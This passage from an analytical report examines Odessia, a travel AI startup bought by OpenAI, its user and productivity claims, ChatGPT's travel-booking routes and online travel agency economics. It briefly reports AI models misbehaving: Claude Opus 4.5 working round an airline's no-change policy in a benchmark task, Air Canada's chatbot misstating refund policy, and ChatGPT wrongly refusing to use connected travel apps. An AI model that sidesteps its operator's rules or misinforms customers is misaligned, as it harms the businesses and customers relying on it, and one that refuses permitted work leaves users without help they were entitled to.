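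The scoring has flaws too. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, and the correct answer is to refuse because the airline's policy does not allow it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had found a way round this. The policy let customers pay to upgrade to a better cabin, where they could change their tickets. The benchmark marked the solution as a failure because its designers had not thought of it. A traveller would probably have welcomed it, though an airline might have closed the loophole.

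τ²-bench tests customer service and does not measure whether an agent plans a good holiday. For a company like Odessia, though, service mistakes are the expensive ones. A dull restaurant suggestion costs the company very little, but a wrongly cancelled flight can cost more than it earned on the whole trip.

### Whether the product was new

Commenters on Davidson's funding post disagreed about Odessia. Klaus Kohlmayer of IDeaS, which makes pricing software for hotels, called it "very slick". Tikhon Bernstam, an investor at Uncommon Capital, wrote that he now went to it first when he thought about travel. Others had seen too many similar products. Jovan Kis, who co-founded TrueStay, complained about "another trip planning chatbot" and was relieved to have moved on. The Mindtrip co-founder who found Odessia familiar also congratulated Davidson on the launch.

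The sceptics, some of them current or former competitors, were right that Odessia's parts were not new. Other companies already offered trip planning in chat, LangChain sells its software to anyone, and travel companies have used global distribution systems for decades. Skift acknowledged in its launch coverage that "another AI travel agent might not be news" and said it was writing about this one because of the founder's history.

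Davidson's best argument was that Odessia went from the first question to the booking, which would have been an advantage over a chatbot that only gives advice. But this depended on the step his video left out, and van der Voort also asked where the user would land after pressing the button. A button that opens an airline's website with the dates filled in is much easier to build than one that buys the ticket.

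There is some reason to think Odessia could complete bookings on its own platform. Davidson said that booking happened "on platform", and Sequoia Capital described everything as "bookable instantly". Both had an interest in the company's success, but any customer could easily have exposed a false claim. The coverage contains no independent account of a completed booking, good or bad.

Even a working version would have been hard to protect from competitors. The editor at Boutique Hotel News pointed out that open-source frameworks and AI infrastructure now let small teams build sophisticated booking tools, and expected only a handful of these tools to last. The editor also thought Davidson understood hotel operations better than most technology founders entering travel. That knowledge is harder to copy than the software, and OpenAI could get it by hiring him.

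### The $60 million figure

Davidson's main evidence that people liked Odessia is that tens of thousands of early users planned more than $60 million a year of travel with it over the summer. Both Vicini's Italian translation and Riehl's English summary include the words "per year", so Davidson probably took the amount users planned over some period in the summer and extrapolated it to a full year.

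A rate of $60 million a year comes to about $15 million of planned travel over a three-month summer. "Tens of thousands" of users could mean 20,000 or several times that. The average would be $750 per user with 20,000 users, $500 with 30,000, and $250 with 60,000.

These averages are low for a holiday with flights and a hotel. At $1,780, the price of the invented Mexico City trip for two, $15 million would pay for about 8,400 trips, or roughly one for every three or four of the 30,000 assumed users. The others might have asked a few questions and left, or planned something much cheaper. A free preview normally attracts many people who only want to look.

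The summer total could also be below $15 million. Davidson did not explain how he calculated the rate, and companies often base such figures on their best recent month. A single month with $5 million of planned travel would give an annual rate of $60 million. Summer is a busy travel season, so the pace might have dropped in the autumn.

It is also unclear what counted as planned. The figure might cover only finished itineraries, or everything anyone added to a trip. In the second case, a customer who saved three hotels to compare for the same weekend would add three stays to the count, despite planning only one.

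張, citing the technology site Unite.AI, correctly reports the figure of more than $60 million as an annual rate. 林 writes that Odessia planned trips worth that much during its short life, which overstates the summer's activity about fourfold. Nobody outside the company has confirmed either version.

Davidson has not said how much travel customers booked, which would be a much better measure of the business than how much they planned. If they had booked 5% of what they planned, Odessia would have sold $750,000 of travel over the summer, or about 420 of those Mexico City trips. Most of that money would have gone to the airlines and hotels.

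## How a very small company used AI agents for its own work

By Davidson's account, Odessia's staff used AI agents for much of the company's own work. His announcement was largely about this, and Сизов summarises it as the story of a founder who built his product by managing teams of AI agents. In the passages Vicini translated, Davidson writes that he started Odessia just as agents were beginning to really work, and that the team threw out its old methods to use them fully. He published this account as he was joining OpenAI, which sells agents.

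### What Davidson says the agents did

Davidson's first principle was "agents everywhere", which meant using them for any need. 張 lists eight areas where Davidson used them: software engineering, strategy, partnerships, design, marketing, customer support, legal work and finance. Kervin (2026), in *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents*, highlights support, legal work, design and partnerships. These uses are more surprising than software engineering, where agents were already common by 2026.

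張 names the areas but not the tasks. For each area, the table gives invented examples of tasks a travel startup could hand to an agent and work a person would probably still have to do.

| Area | A job for an agent | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Fix a fault in the hotel search and run the tests | Decide whether to release the change |
| Strategy | Compare the features and fees of twenty rival planners | Choose which travellers to go after |
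| Partnerships | Find suitable hotel groups and draft the first emails | Negotiate and sign |
| Design | Draw six versions of the map page | Pick one and watch customers use it |
| Marketing | Write ten versions of an advertisement | Make sure that the claims are true |
| Customer support | Answer a question about baggage | Help a family stuck at an airport |
| Legal | Flag odd clauses in a supplier's contract | Decide whether to accept the risk |
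| Finance | Match card payments to bookings | Approve spending and sign the accounts |

Davidson credits context and skills with making this work. Context is the information a model can use during a job, such as a contract or earlier emails with a hotel. A language model starts each job without any record of the last one unless software provides it. If a support agent needs to use what the partnerships agent agreed with a hotel, the company has to keep notes where both agents can read them.

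People who build agents use "skill" to mean a set of written instructions for a recurring job. A refund skill might have the agent find the booking, read the supplier's cancellation terms, work out the amount, draft a reply, and ask a person to approve anything above $200. If the agent gets the amount wrong because a hotel's cancellation deadline is in local time, someone adds a line about time zones, which the agent can use for every later refund. Skills are like manuals for new staff, except that an agent may follow an instruction that makes no sense, which a new employee would usually notice.

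The agents also worked around the clock, according to Riehl, and Davidson's own use of them rose steeply through 2026. A typical arrangement is to give agents a list of faults in the evening and look at their repairs in the morning. A full week has 168 hours, about four times as many as a normal working week of 40, but somebody has to check the results. If agents leave 30 repairs overnight and each takes 15 minutes to review, one person needs seven and a half hours, nearly a full working day.

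Kieran, who writes the Solo Founders newsletter, said the team doing the checking had seven people, with "founding" in their job titles and meaningful ownership. Davidson considered them as committed as any co-founder. If the seven don't include Davidson, this count matches the team of eight that Skift reported in June.

A company also remains responsible for what its software tells customers. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

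### Forty hours of work in two

Davidson's boldest claim is that he could finish within two hours tasks that would normally take 40. Riehl reports this without saying which tasks Davidson meant or how he arrived at the 40 hours.

Such a gain is possible. Suppose Davidson gives five separate jobs, each a full day's work for one person, to five agents. If he spends 10 minutes explaining each job and 14 minutes checking the result, he spends two hours of his own time on 40 hours of work.

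However, the gain depends heavily on the checking. If he needs an hour to review each job properly, he spends nearly six hours in all, and the gain falls to about sevenfold. If he checks quickly but has to redo one of the five jobs himself because the result is useless, he spends ten hours, and the gain is only fourfold.

The 40 hours are also hard to measure because nobody did the same work without agents. Davidson studied philosophy and economics, so programming that would take him a week might take an experienced engineer a day. If an agent did it in two hours, it would save him 38 hours but would save a company with an engineer only six.

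Even if the figure is right for some tasks, it does not follow that Odessia as a whole worked twenty times faster. Let *f* be the share of the company's original working time that goes on tasks agents can speed up twentyfold, and suppose the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/20)

The first part of the sum, 1 − *f*, is the work that agents do not speed up, and *f*/20 is what remains of the work that they do. For a week that used to take 40 hours, the results are:

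| Share of work agents speed up (*f*) | Hours the week's work now takes | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30.5 | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 21 | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 11.5 | 3.5 times |
| 90% | 5.8 | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 2 | 20 times |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If agents did 50% of the work instantly, the company would only double its speed. To work ten times as fast, Odessia would have had to do about 95% of its work twenty times as fast.

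A travel company spends a lot of time waiting for other people. Suppose connecting to a hotel supplier takes five working days of programming, then 15 more for the supplier to test and approve it. If agents cut the programming to a couple of hours, the connection would still take just over 15 days, down from 20.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known experiment on this question is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude models.

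The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%.

The trial doesn't show that agents slowed Odessia down. The programmers in it knew their large projects extremely well, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Odessia started with no old code, and its tools were about a year newer, a long time in this field. The trial is a better reason to be cautious about Davidson's figure, because it shows that skilled people can misjudge their own gains even just after doing the work.

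But the programmers underestimated their time by a factor of only about 1.5, which is far too small to explain a twentyfold gain. If Davidson was wrong by the same factor, his two hours were really three, and he was still working about 13 times as fast. The choice of tasks is a bigger worry, because people tend to remember and repeat their most impressive examples, and Davidson was writing a celebratory post.

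METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Ten programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI. It also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, which is how Davidson says he worked.

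Anthropic reported a much higher figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It used its Claude model to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken with and without help. The typical saving was about 80%, which makes people five times as fast. But nobody timed the work, and the estimate leaves out the time people spent checking and correcting the answers after the conversation. Davidson claims a saving of 95%, which would mean his tasks took a quarter of the time that Anthropic's estimate implies.

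These studies are old by AI standards, and agents had improved a great deal by the time Odessia closed. A twentyfold gain is believable for some well-chosen tasks, but not as an average for everything the company did, because so much of a travel startup's work is dealing with suppliers, investors and customers.

### The comparison with Sonder

Davidson also cites his previous company, Sonder, as evidence. He writes that Sonder took more than a thousand people and a decade to reach $600 million in revenue, and that his approach to Odessia was radically different.

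Every apartment Sonder added required more cleaning, maintenance and guest support, according to Sacra's *Sonder's Control Creates Operational Complexity*, while hotels looked after the rooms that Odessia sold. Davidson would not have needed cleaners even if he had started the same business in 2015 without any AI.

Sonder's 2024 revenue was about $440,000 for each of its more than 1,400 employees. Odessia's $60 million a year is not directly comparable, because it measures the travel users planned rather than revenue. It came to $6.7 million for each of the nine team members, 15 times Sonder's revenue per employee. If customers had booked 5% of those trips and Odessia had kept a tenth of the price, it would have earned $300,000 a year, or about $33,000 per person, less than a tenth of Sonder's figure.

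The companies were also at different stages. Sonder had fewer than a thousand employees in its first year, and Odessia never had to run a large business for ten years. Davidson had learned a great deal in the meantime, and much of his team seems to have come from Sonder and already knew the industry.

Small software companies could do a lot before AI agents existed. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. A fairer test of how much agents helped Odessia would compare it with a travel startup of the same age and funding that did not use them, but by 2026 there may not have been one. The tens of trip-planning startups that PhocusWire counted could buy much the same agents, so if agents made Odessia faster, they probably did the same for its competitors.

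Kieran writes that Odessia's product was live within five months and already felt "remarkably complete". Agents very likely helped Odessia build it that quickly. Riehl suggests that the way Odessia was built may also explain why Davidson sold it within a year. That is harder to judge, since the timing of a sale depends at least as much on the buyer.

### Whether this was what OpenAI wanted

張 writes that OpenAI is most interested in Davidson's way of running a company, but cites no source, and OpenAI has not confirmed the claim.

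The idea is plausible because OpenAI wants businesses to give its agents longer and more varied jobs. In its announcement of another acquisition, *OpenAI to acquire Ona*, OpenAI wrote that the most valuable work of Codex, its agent for programming and other complex tasks, now takes "hours or days, rather than minutes". Ona's technology gives agents a secure place to keep working after a person closes their laptop. Davidson says he had agents working day and night on everything from contracts to marketing. Unlike most of OpenAI's own engineers, he has used them to run a travel company, so he would know where they get stuck and what a small business needs from them.

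But OpenAI could learn the same things from its many customers without buying a company. It bought Ona for a particular technology, and nobody has reported that Odessia had anything similar for managing agents. OpenAI's spokesperson praised Davidson's record in travel and did not mention how he had run his companies. Davidson also described his new job in terms of travel.

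## How ChatGPT sells travel

People were using ChatGPT to plan trips long before Davidson joined OpenAI, but they have nearly always paid on the website of a hotel, an airline or an online travel agency. Since 2023, OpenAI has tried several ways to shorten the path from a question to a booking.

| Route | What the user does | Who supplies the rooms and flights | Where payment happens | What became of it |
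|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, March 2023 | Switches on a travel company's plugin and asks a question | That company | The company's website | OpenAI ended them in April 2024 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gives ChatGPT a task to carry out in a web browser | Any website it can use | That website | ChatGPT Work's browser now does similar jobs |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | Presses a buy button in the chat | Nobody: it sold goods, not travel | Inside ChatGPT | OpenAI retreated from it in March 2026 |
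| Apps in ChatGPT, October 2025 | Connects a company's app and searches in the chat | The company behind the app | Usually the company's website | The main route at the end of 2026 |
| Advertising, 2026 | Clicks on an advertisement | The advertiser | The advertiser's website | Little is known about travel advertising |

In July 2026 OpenAI began calling its apps "plugins", the name it had used for an earlier system that it shut down in 2024.

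### Plugins and browsing

Expedia and KAYAK were among the first companies to build ChatGPT plugins in 2023. When a subscriber switched one on and asked for, say, flights to Rome, ChatGPT sent a request to the company's system and wrote up the results with booking links. Omio, which sells train, bus, ferry and plane tickets, joined the same year. OpenAI's *How Omio is building the future of conversational travel* (2026) gives the example of asking whether to take a train or a flight from Paris to Barcelona. ChatGPT answered from Omio's live prices and availability.

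These plugins lasted about a year. Users could not start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and existing ones stopped working on 9 April, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, a guide by the software company Drag. OpenAI replaced them with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could also connect to other companies' systems.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, instead operated a web browser much as a person does, reading the page, typing dates into the search form and clicking on results. This let it use a hotel's website without an agreement with the hotel. Сизов recalls that OpenAI mentioned travel as a possible use from the start. Using websites this way is slower than querying a company's system directly, because websites are built for people, and a pop-up or CAPTCHA can stop the agent halfway through a booking.

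Logins were another obstacle, since travellers must sign in to reach their loyalty points, saved cards and existing bookings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced a partial solution on 25 August. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, can now keep working on some websites after the user signs in. The user types the password into the site's login screen, where the model cannot see it, and may not have to sign in again next time.

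### The retreat from Instant Checkout

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025. It let shoppers find a product in ChatGPT, confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving the chat. The seller shipped the product and handled any return. At launch, Americans could buy from Etsy's sellers, one item at a time, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants that use Shopify's online shop software, VentureBeat reported. Merchants paid a small fee on each sale.

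PhocusWire reported that no travel brands took part in the launch. But that November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said users might one day book hotels in "one click" through ChatGPT, according to AltexSoft's *ChatGPT Can Inspire the Trip but OTAs Still Close the Sale*.

On 5 March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT* that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, checkout would move from the product listings in ChatGPT's search results to specific apps that plug into ChatGPT. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* quotes more of the statement: "Instant Checkout is moving to Apps, where purchases can happen more seamlessly." OpenAI also confirmed the change to Skift, which reported it in *ChatGPT Bails on Transactions*.

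OpenAI gave its own explanation on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*. It wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. The post did not mention weak sales.

AltexSoft states that OpenAI never launched direct hotel or flight booking in ChatGPT, and Martin Peers wrote in The Information that Instant Checkout was not a travel-booking service. Some coverage gives the impression that OpenAI had stopped selling hotel rooms, though; hotel.report, for instance, wrote that OpenAI had been testing a checkout that let people book hotels. In March, OpenAI gave up Instant Checkout, a payment system that it might later have extended to travel. That prospect alone had worried investors enough that Expedia's shares jumped by more than 12% at the news.

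### Why people researched but didn't buy

A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had realised people were using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them. In the same report, The Information said the reasons for the change of plan were unclear.

One possible reason is that there was too little to buy. The Decoder reported that Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, and blamed the AI companies for the delay. Shopifreaks adds that OpenAI had not yet set up the systems to collect and pay state sales taxes that it would have needed to sell widely in the United States.

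Etsy had millions of items on sale through Instant Checkout but saw few purchases, its spokesperson told Modern Retail (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart executive Daniel Danker told WIRED that conversion rates were a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that required a click to Walmart's site.

This was not a controlled experiment. The two groups of products may have differed, and people who click through to a shop are probably keener to buy. Still, Danker's explanation makes sense. Customers who already had items in their Walmart cart did not want to pay for another one separately and feared that five purchases would arrive in five boxes.

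Regular Walmart customers already have a card and an address on file with the store. Paying in ChatGPT saved them a few clicks at most, and they had to do without the cart and any loyalty benefits. An executive at another large retailer told Modern Retail in October 2025 that Instant Checkout would also need coupons and live stock levels before it was ready, but it never got them.

Trust probably matters as well. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) reports an Accenture finding that only 9% of people want AI to buy things for them. Accenture helps companies build AI shopping tools, so it has little reason to understate the demand. Clayton Nelson of Expedia told Modern Retail that travellers prefer to book with a brand they trust, though Expedia has a commercial interest in that claim.

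The share of travellers who used ChatGPT or similar tools "extensively" to plan trips more than doubled in a year from about 13%, according to a Skift Research and McKinsey survey cited in Skift's *What OTA Investors Got Wrong About the ChatGPT Checkout Walkback*.

### Why a hotel room is harder to sell than a vase

A vase on Etsy may cost the same for months, so the seller can send OpenAI a product feed, a file listing each item's price and stock, and update it occasionally.

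A hotel has far too many prices for that. Take a small one with five types of room and four rates for each, such as with or without breakfast. Guests can arrive on any of the next 365 days, stay for one to 14 nights, and come in parties of one to four. That makes

5 × 4 × 365 × 14 × 4 = 408,800

possible combinations, each with a price that can change whenever somebody else books. ChatGPT would have to ask the hotel's system for the price of the exact stay.

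The cheapest price may also come with conditions that matter more than the saving. The same room could cost $180 if the guest cannot cancel and $210 if she can cancel until the day before. A cheaper flight might not include a suitcase or the right to change the date. Hiding these choices behind a buy button will anger customers, but explaining them all means the purchase is no longer instant.

Mistakes in travellers' details are also more serious than a small error in a delivery address, which may delay a parcel. A wrong name on an air ticket can keep someone off the plane.

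Refunds are the biggest difference between selling travel and selling goods. A customer who dislikes a vase can return it, but travellers can't return a hotel stay, as Trivago's chief executive, Johannes Thomas, pointed out on LinkedIn. He argued that they therefore need much more trust before they pay. If an airline cancels a flight at midnight, the passenger also needs somebody to find another one. PhocusWire quotes Coney Dongre, a research manager at Phocuswright, as saying that selling travel always involves more than the transaction itself.

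Google had trouble with this too. It launched Book on Google in 2015 and closed it in 2022 after too few people used it, according to hotel.report. Google is trying again with hotel booking in AI Mode, where the hotel or booking site remains responsible for customer service. OpenAI could offer checkout again under a similar arrangement.

### How apps in ChatGPT work

OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025, a week after Instant Checkout. Booking.com and Expedia were among the pilot partners, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*. On 17 December, OpenAI announced in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that all developers could submit apps for review and that users could find apps in a new directory.

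The apps use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets an AI assistant get live information from another company's system. The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026) gives room availability as an example. A traveller connects a hotel company's app to ChatGPT, describes the stay and browses rooms with current prices in the chat. The traveller then follows a link to book on the hotel's own website.

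The hotel group Accor launched its ChatGPT app in January 2026. Guests can search in more than 20 languages and compare public rates with loyalty members' rates, but they book on Accor's platform. According to The Hotel Blueprint, the appeal is that Accor appears in ChatGPT and still keeps the sale, the payment and the guest's information.

Later hotel and airline apps followed much the same pattern. Radisson's app, with more than 1,000 hotels, and Motel 6's, with nearly 1,500 motels, launched a day apart in July. Constantin found that neither lets customers pay in the chat, though Radisson says in-chat booking will come later. EasyJet's app, released in October, searches flights and package holidays and can check whether a flight is on time, but customers book on easyJet's websites (Adams, 2026, *easyJet Launches Flight and Holiday Search in ChatGPT*).

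The travel companies seem to have chosen to keep payment on their own sites, since OpenAI allows apps to take payment inside ChatGPT. In March it presented a Walmart app that lets customers link their accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart without leaving ChatGPT. A hotel group could offer something similar, though it would have to fit all the booking conditions and traveller details into a small window.

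A more basic problem is getting ChatGPT to use the apps at all. Skift tested the apps of Booking.com, Expedia and Viator, which sells tours and activities, for *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026). Even after the testers connected all three, ChatGPT at first said it could not use them. Each worked after more prompting, but most people would have given up after the first refusal. Anthropic's Claude had much less trouble with its own travel apps. Skift ran only a few tests in July, so ChatGPT may have improved since.

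According to *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI announced at its developer conference on 29 September that ChatGPT would start suggesting apps during a conversation when one could help. Someone who asks about Lisbon could then see a hotel app they hadn't known about. Developers can also build interactive panels that stay open beside the chat, which would suit a map of hotels or a day-by-day itinerary.

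### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. For a hotel, an advertisement is simpler than an app. The hotel pays to appear near an answer about Lisbon, for example, and anyone who clicks goes to the hotel's website. OpenAI doesn't need live prices and has no part in the booking.

林 writes that OpenAI is still developing travel advertising and booking features for ChatGPT, but gives no source. This would be a natural step, since OpenAI can earn money from people who research trips in ChatGPT even if they never pay there. After OpenAI retreated from Instant Checkout, Search Engine Land observed that product discovery in ChatGPT was growing faster than purchases.

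### OpenAI's travel customers

OpenAI also sells its models to the companies that ChatGPT sends travellers to. In *Booking.com and OpenAI personalize travel at scale*, OpenAI describes how Booking.com combined GPT models with its own data on properties, prices and availability to make the AI Trip Planner. The first version took 10 weeks to build. The planner suggests destinations, builds itineraries and looks up available rooms.

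Booking.com already had hundreds of search filters, but they only helped people who knew exactly what they wanted. "There's no filter for heart-shaped beds or Elvis impersonators," says Rob Francis, its chief technology officer. Customers can now type "sunset views" into the company's Smart Filters, which use a small OpenAI model to look for them in reviews, photographs and listings. Other tools summarise reviews, help hosts reply to guests and answer questions about a property, such as whether the pool is open in winter.

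On a page advertising its models, OpenAI reports that customers stayed longer on the site and contacted support less often, but it gives no figures.

Omio is an even closer partner. It sells tickets from more than 3,000 transport companies in 47 countries, and it has followed its 2023 ChatGPT service with a newer one. Its engineers also write software with Codex, and Omio estimates that many products now take about a fifth as long to develop. This gain is much smaller than Davidson's twentyfold, but it covers whole products, so it is a better guide to what a travel company can expect.

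These relationships give OpenAI a reason to be careful about selling travel itself. Booking.com told OpenAI that it wants to build a companion that helps customers throughout a trip and rebooks canceled flights. If ChatGPT did the same, OpenAI would be competing with a company that buys its models and supplies it with hotel rooms.

### What travellers could do at the end of 2026

By November 2026, somebody planning a weekend in Lisbon could ask ChatGPT where to stay, check live fares with easyJet's app and look for a room with Radisson's. She would then pay each company on its own website. She could also ask ChatGPT Work to use the websites for her, if the sites allowed it. Either way, she would have two separate bookings, and if her flight moved to the next day, she would have to deal with the hotel herself.

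OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has described a more ambitious "digital front door", where a single conversation with a customer runs from the booking until after the stay. The Japanese travel news site トラベルボイス reported his talk six days before the Odessia announcement. Taylor also co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to businesses, so he may have had hotels' and airlines' own agents in mind more than ChatGPT.

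OpenAI did not name a travel product when it welcomed Davidson, and no travel feature of its own has surfaced since. Travel companies have made the new launches. On 24 November, Dohop, which provides booking technology to airlines, released a ChatGPT plugin that finds direct flights and trips that combine several airlines. The press release *Dohop Launches One of the First ChatGPT Plugins for Bookable Direct Flights* (Thailand Business News, 2026) stresses that bookings and extras stay in the airlines' own channels. On 1 December, Minor Hotels launched an app with live rates for its 12 brands, including Anantara and NH, according to Adams's *Minor Hotels Launches App in ChatGPT for Its 12 Brands* (2026).

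### Where Odessia could help

Neither OpenAI nor Davidson has described what he will build, so any link between Odessia and these routes is a matter of analysis.

The clearest gap in the apps, as in the 2023 plugins, is that each one shows only what its own company sells. easyJet has no reason to check that its flight arrives before Radisson's front desk closes. Odessia combined flights, hotels and activities from different suppliers into one plan, with a map and a calendar. Its team could build a similar planner for ChatGPT and leave payment to the travel companies, which would fit the policy OpenAI adopted in March. Davidson also knows how badly linking two booking systems can go, because he spent much of his last year at Sonder working to connect its system to Marriott's.

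Odessia's staff could use their knowledge of how travel bookings go wrong to improve ChatGPT Work's browser. An agent on a hotel website needs to check the cancellation deadline, notice any resort fee and stop before making a non-refundable payment. The staff could write instructions for these steps and test them on real trips. But they may have little experience with agents that browse websites. Nothing published shows whether Odessia used suppliers' websites or only their data connections.

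Odessia could help most if OpenAI returned to checkout, but this is the least likely route for now. 張 reports that Odessia could process bookings itself, which ChatGPT has never done for travel. Odessia's supplier contacts and accreditation, if OpenAI obtained them, would save some time but would not provide customer service on ChatGPT's scale. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users booked one trip a year, OpenAI would have 12 million bookings to support. If one in ten of those needed half an hour of staff time, the work would take 600,000 hours a year, or about 300 full-time employees. AI agents could do some of it, but OpenAI would still need people for the cases they got wrong.

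Odessia has less to offer in advertising, since nobody has reported that it sold any. But Davidson has a good idea of what a hotel will pay for a guest, because Sonder spent millions on marketing and commissions to fill its rooms.

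## Who earns when an AI makes the booking

When a guest books a hotel through an online travel agency, most of the money goes to the hotel and the agency keeps a share, called its take rate. The agency spends part of that share on advertising to attract guests. An AI company could earn some of this money by sending guests to the agency, or more of it by handling the booking itself.

### One hotel booking

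An agency's average take rate is its yearly revenue divided by its gross bookings, the total price of the travel it sold. Expedia's accounts for 2024 show revenue of $13.7 billion on bookings of $110.9 billion, or 12.3%. Booking Holdings had $23.7 billion on $165.6 billion, or 14.3%. Within these averages, hotels generally pay agencies a much larger share than airlines do. The revenue also includes advertising, such as payments from hotels that want a better place in the search results. Morningstar's *Expedia Group Inc* puts advertising at 8% of Expedia's sales, so without it the take rate would be a little over 11%.

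On a five-night stay at $200 a night before taxes, an agency charging Booking's rate of about 14% keeps $140 of the $1,000, and the hotel gets $860.

Finding the guest costs money too. Booking Holdings spent about $7.3 billion on marketing in 2024, or $44 for every $1,000 of travel it sold. That leaves $96 of the commission for staff, card fees, customer service and profit.

The $44 is an average across guests who cost almost nothing to attract and guests who cost a lot. Ehsan (2026), in *How Booking Holdings and Expedia Are Taking Opposite Bets*, reports that the share of Booking's consumer business that comes directly has stayed in the mid-60s per cent. If all the marketing money went on the remaining third or so of the business, each $1,000 stay in that group would cost about $125 in advertising, nearly the whole commission. The true figure is lower, because some of the money pays for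 general advertising that brings in direct customers. But an agency clearly earns far more from a guest who opens its app than from one who clicks on an advertisement.

Either the agency or the hotel can be the merchant of record, the business that charges the guest. If the agency is, it charges the guest $1,000 and later passes $860 to the hotel. If the hotel is, it charges the guest and the agency bills the hotel for the $140. Booking handles the payment on about 73% of its gross bookings, according to Ehsan.

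Taking the payment is risky for the agency. If the hotel goes out of business before the guest arrives and she disputes the charge, her card company takes the $1,000 back from the merchant of record. An agency that had already paid the hotel would have to try to recover that money. If it failed, it would lose $860, as much as the commission on about six other stays.

### The same booking with an AI company involved

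The table reworks the $1,000 stay. The agency's share and advertising cost come from Booking's accounts, while the AI company's fees for a referral and for a direct booking are assumptions. All amounts are before card fees and customer service costs.

| Route | Hotel | Agency, after advertising or referral fees | Advertiser or AI company | Who answers for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guest finds the agency through advertising | $860 | $96 | $44 to search engines and other advertisers' sites | Agency or hotel |
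| The AI refers the guest to the agency | $860 | $96 | $44 to the AI company | Agency or hotel |
| The AI company acts as the agency | $860 | Nothing | $140 to the AI company | AI company or hotel |
| The AI books directly with the hotel | $950 | Nothing | $50 to the AI company | Hotel |

With a referral, the AI company does roughly what Google does now. The agency is no worse off unless the AI company charges more than Google, and it could be better off if several AI companies compete to send it guests. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein made this case, according to *Bernstein outlines potential AI bull case for OTA stocks amid uncertainty*. They suggested that AI could weaken Google's hold on travel advertising, make customers cheaper to find, and bring online some of the trips people still book offline.

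An AI company that acts as the agency earns about three times as much per stay, but it takes on the agency's work. If it is the merchant of record, card fees might cost it $30 of the $140. It also needs a supply of rooms, and a wholesaler or partner agency that provides them will want part of the commission. It also has to help guests who arrive to find that the hotel has no record of their booking.

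The hotel does best when the booking is direct, because it keeps $90 more than it would through an agency and can spend some of that on a discount or a free breakfast. But the $50 fee could rise. A hotel that pays an agency $140 for a guest would still gain by paying an AI company $130 instead. If most travellers used a single assistant, its owner could raise the fee close to the agency's commission, and only competition from other assistants would keep it down.

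### What Odessia's trips would have been worth

According to Davidson, Odessia's users planned travel at a rate of more than $60 million a year. If they had booked all of it through Odessia, the company would have earned about $7.4 million a year in revenue at Expedia's take rate, or about $8.6 million at Booking's. A small agency would probably have earned less. If its flight and room suppliers had kept half the commission, the $7.4 million would have been $3.7 million.

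Even the full $60 million is tiny by the standards of online travel. Travellers spent $27 billion through Expedia in the last quarter of 2025, according to OTP Bank's *Expedia is performing strongly, but even that wasn't enough*, or about $60 million every five hours.

A $7.4 million business would have been excellent for nine people but too small to matter much to OpenAI, which could earn far more from ChatGPT's own audience. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each booked one $1,000 stay a year, the referral fees in the table would bring in about $530 million. Acting as the agency would bring in about $1.7 billion, before the costs of doing that work.

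### Meta's Muse

Meta entered travel booking before OpenAI. On 8 September 2026, it launched Muse, a personal AI agent for users in the United States. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and has its own web browser, which the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It can reserve transport and rooms but asks for approval before buying anything, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*.

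Muse books some of its flights through Duffel, a British company that connects software to airlines' booking systems. Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, described the arrangement to PhocusWire. A booking goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks Muse for a flight, and Duffel supplies live options.
2. The user chooses one and approves the payment in Link, Stripe's digital wallet.
3. Link gives the airline a virtual card number that works only once, so the airline never sees the user's own card.
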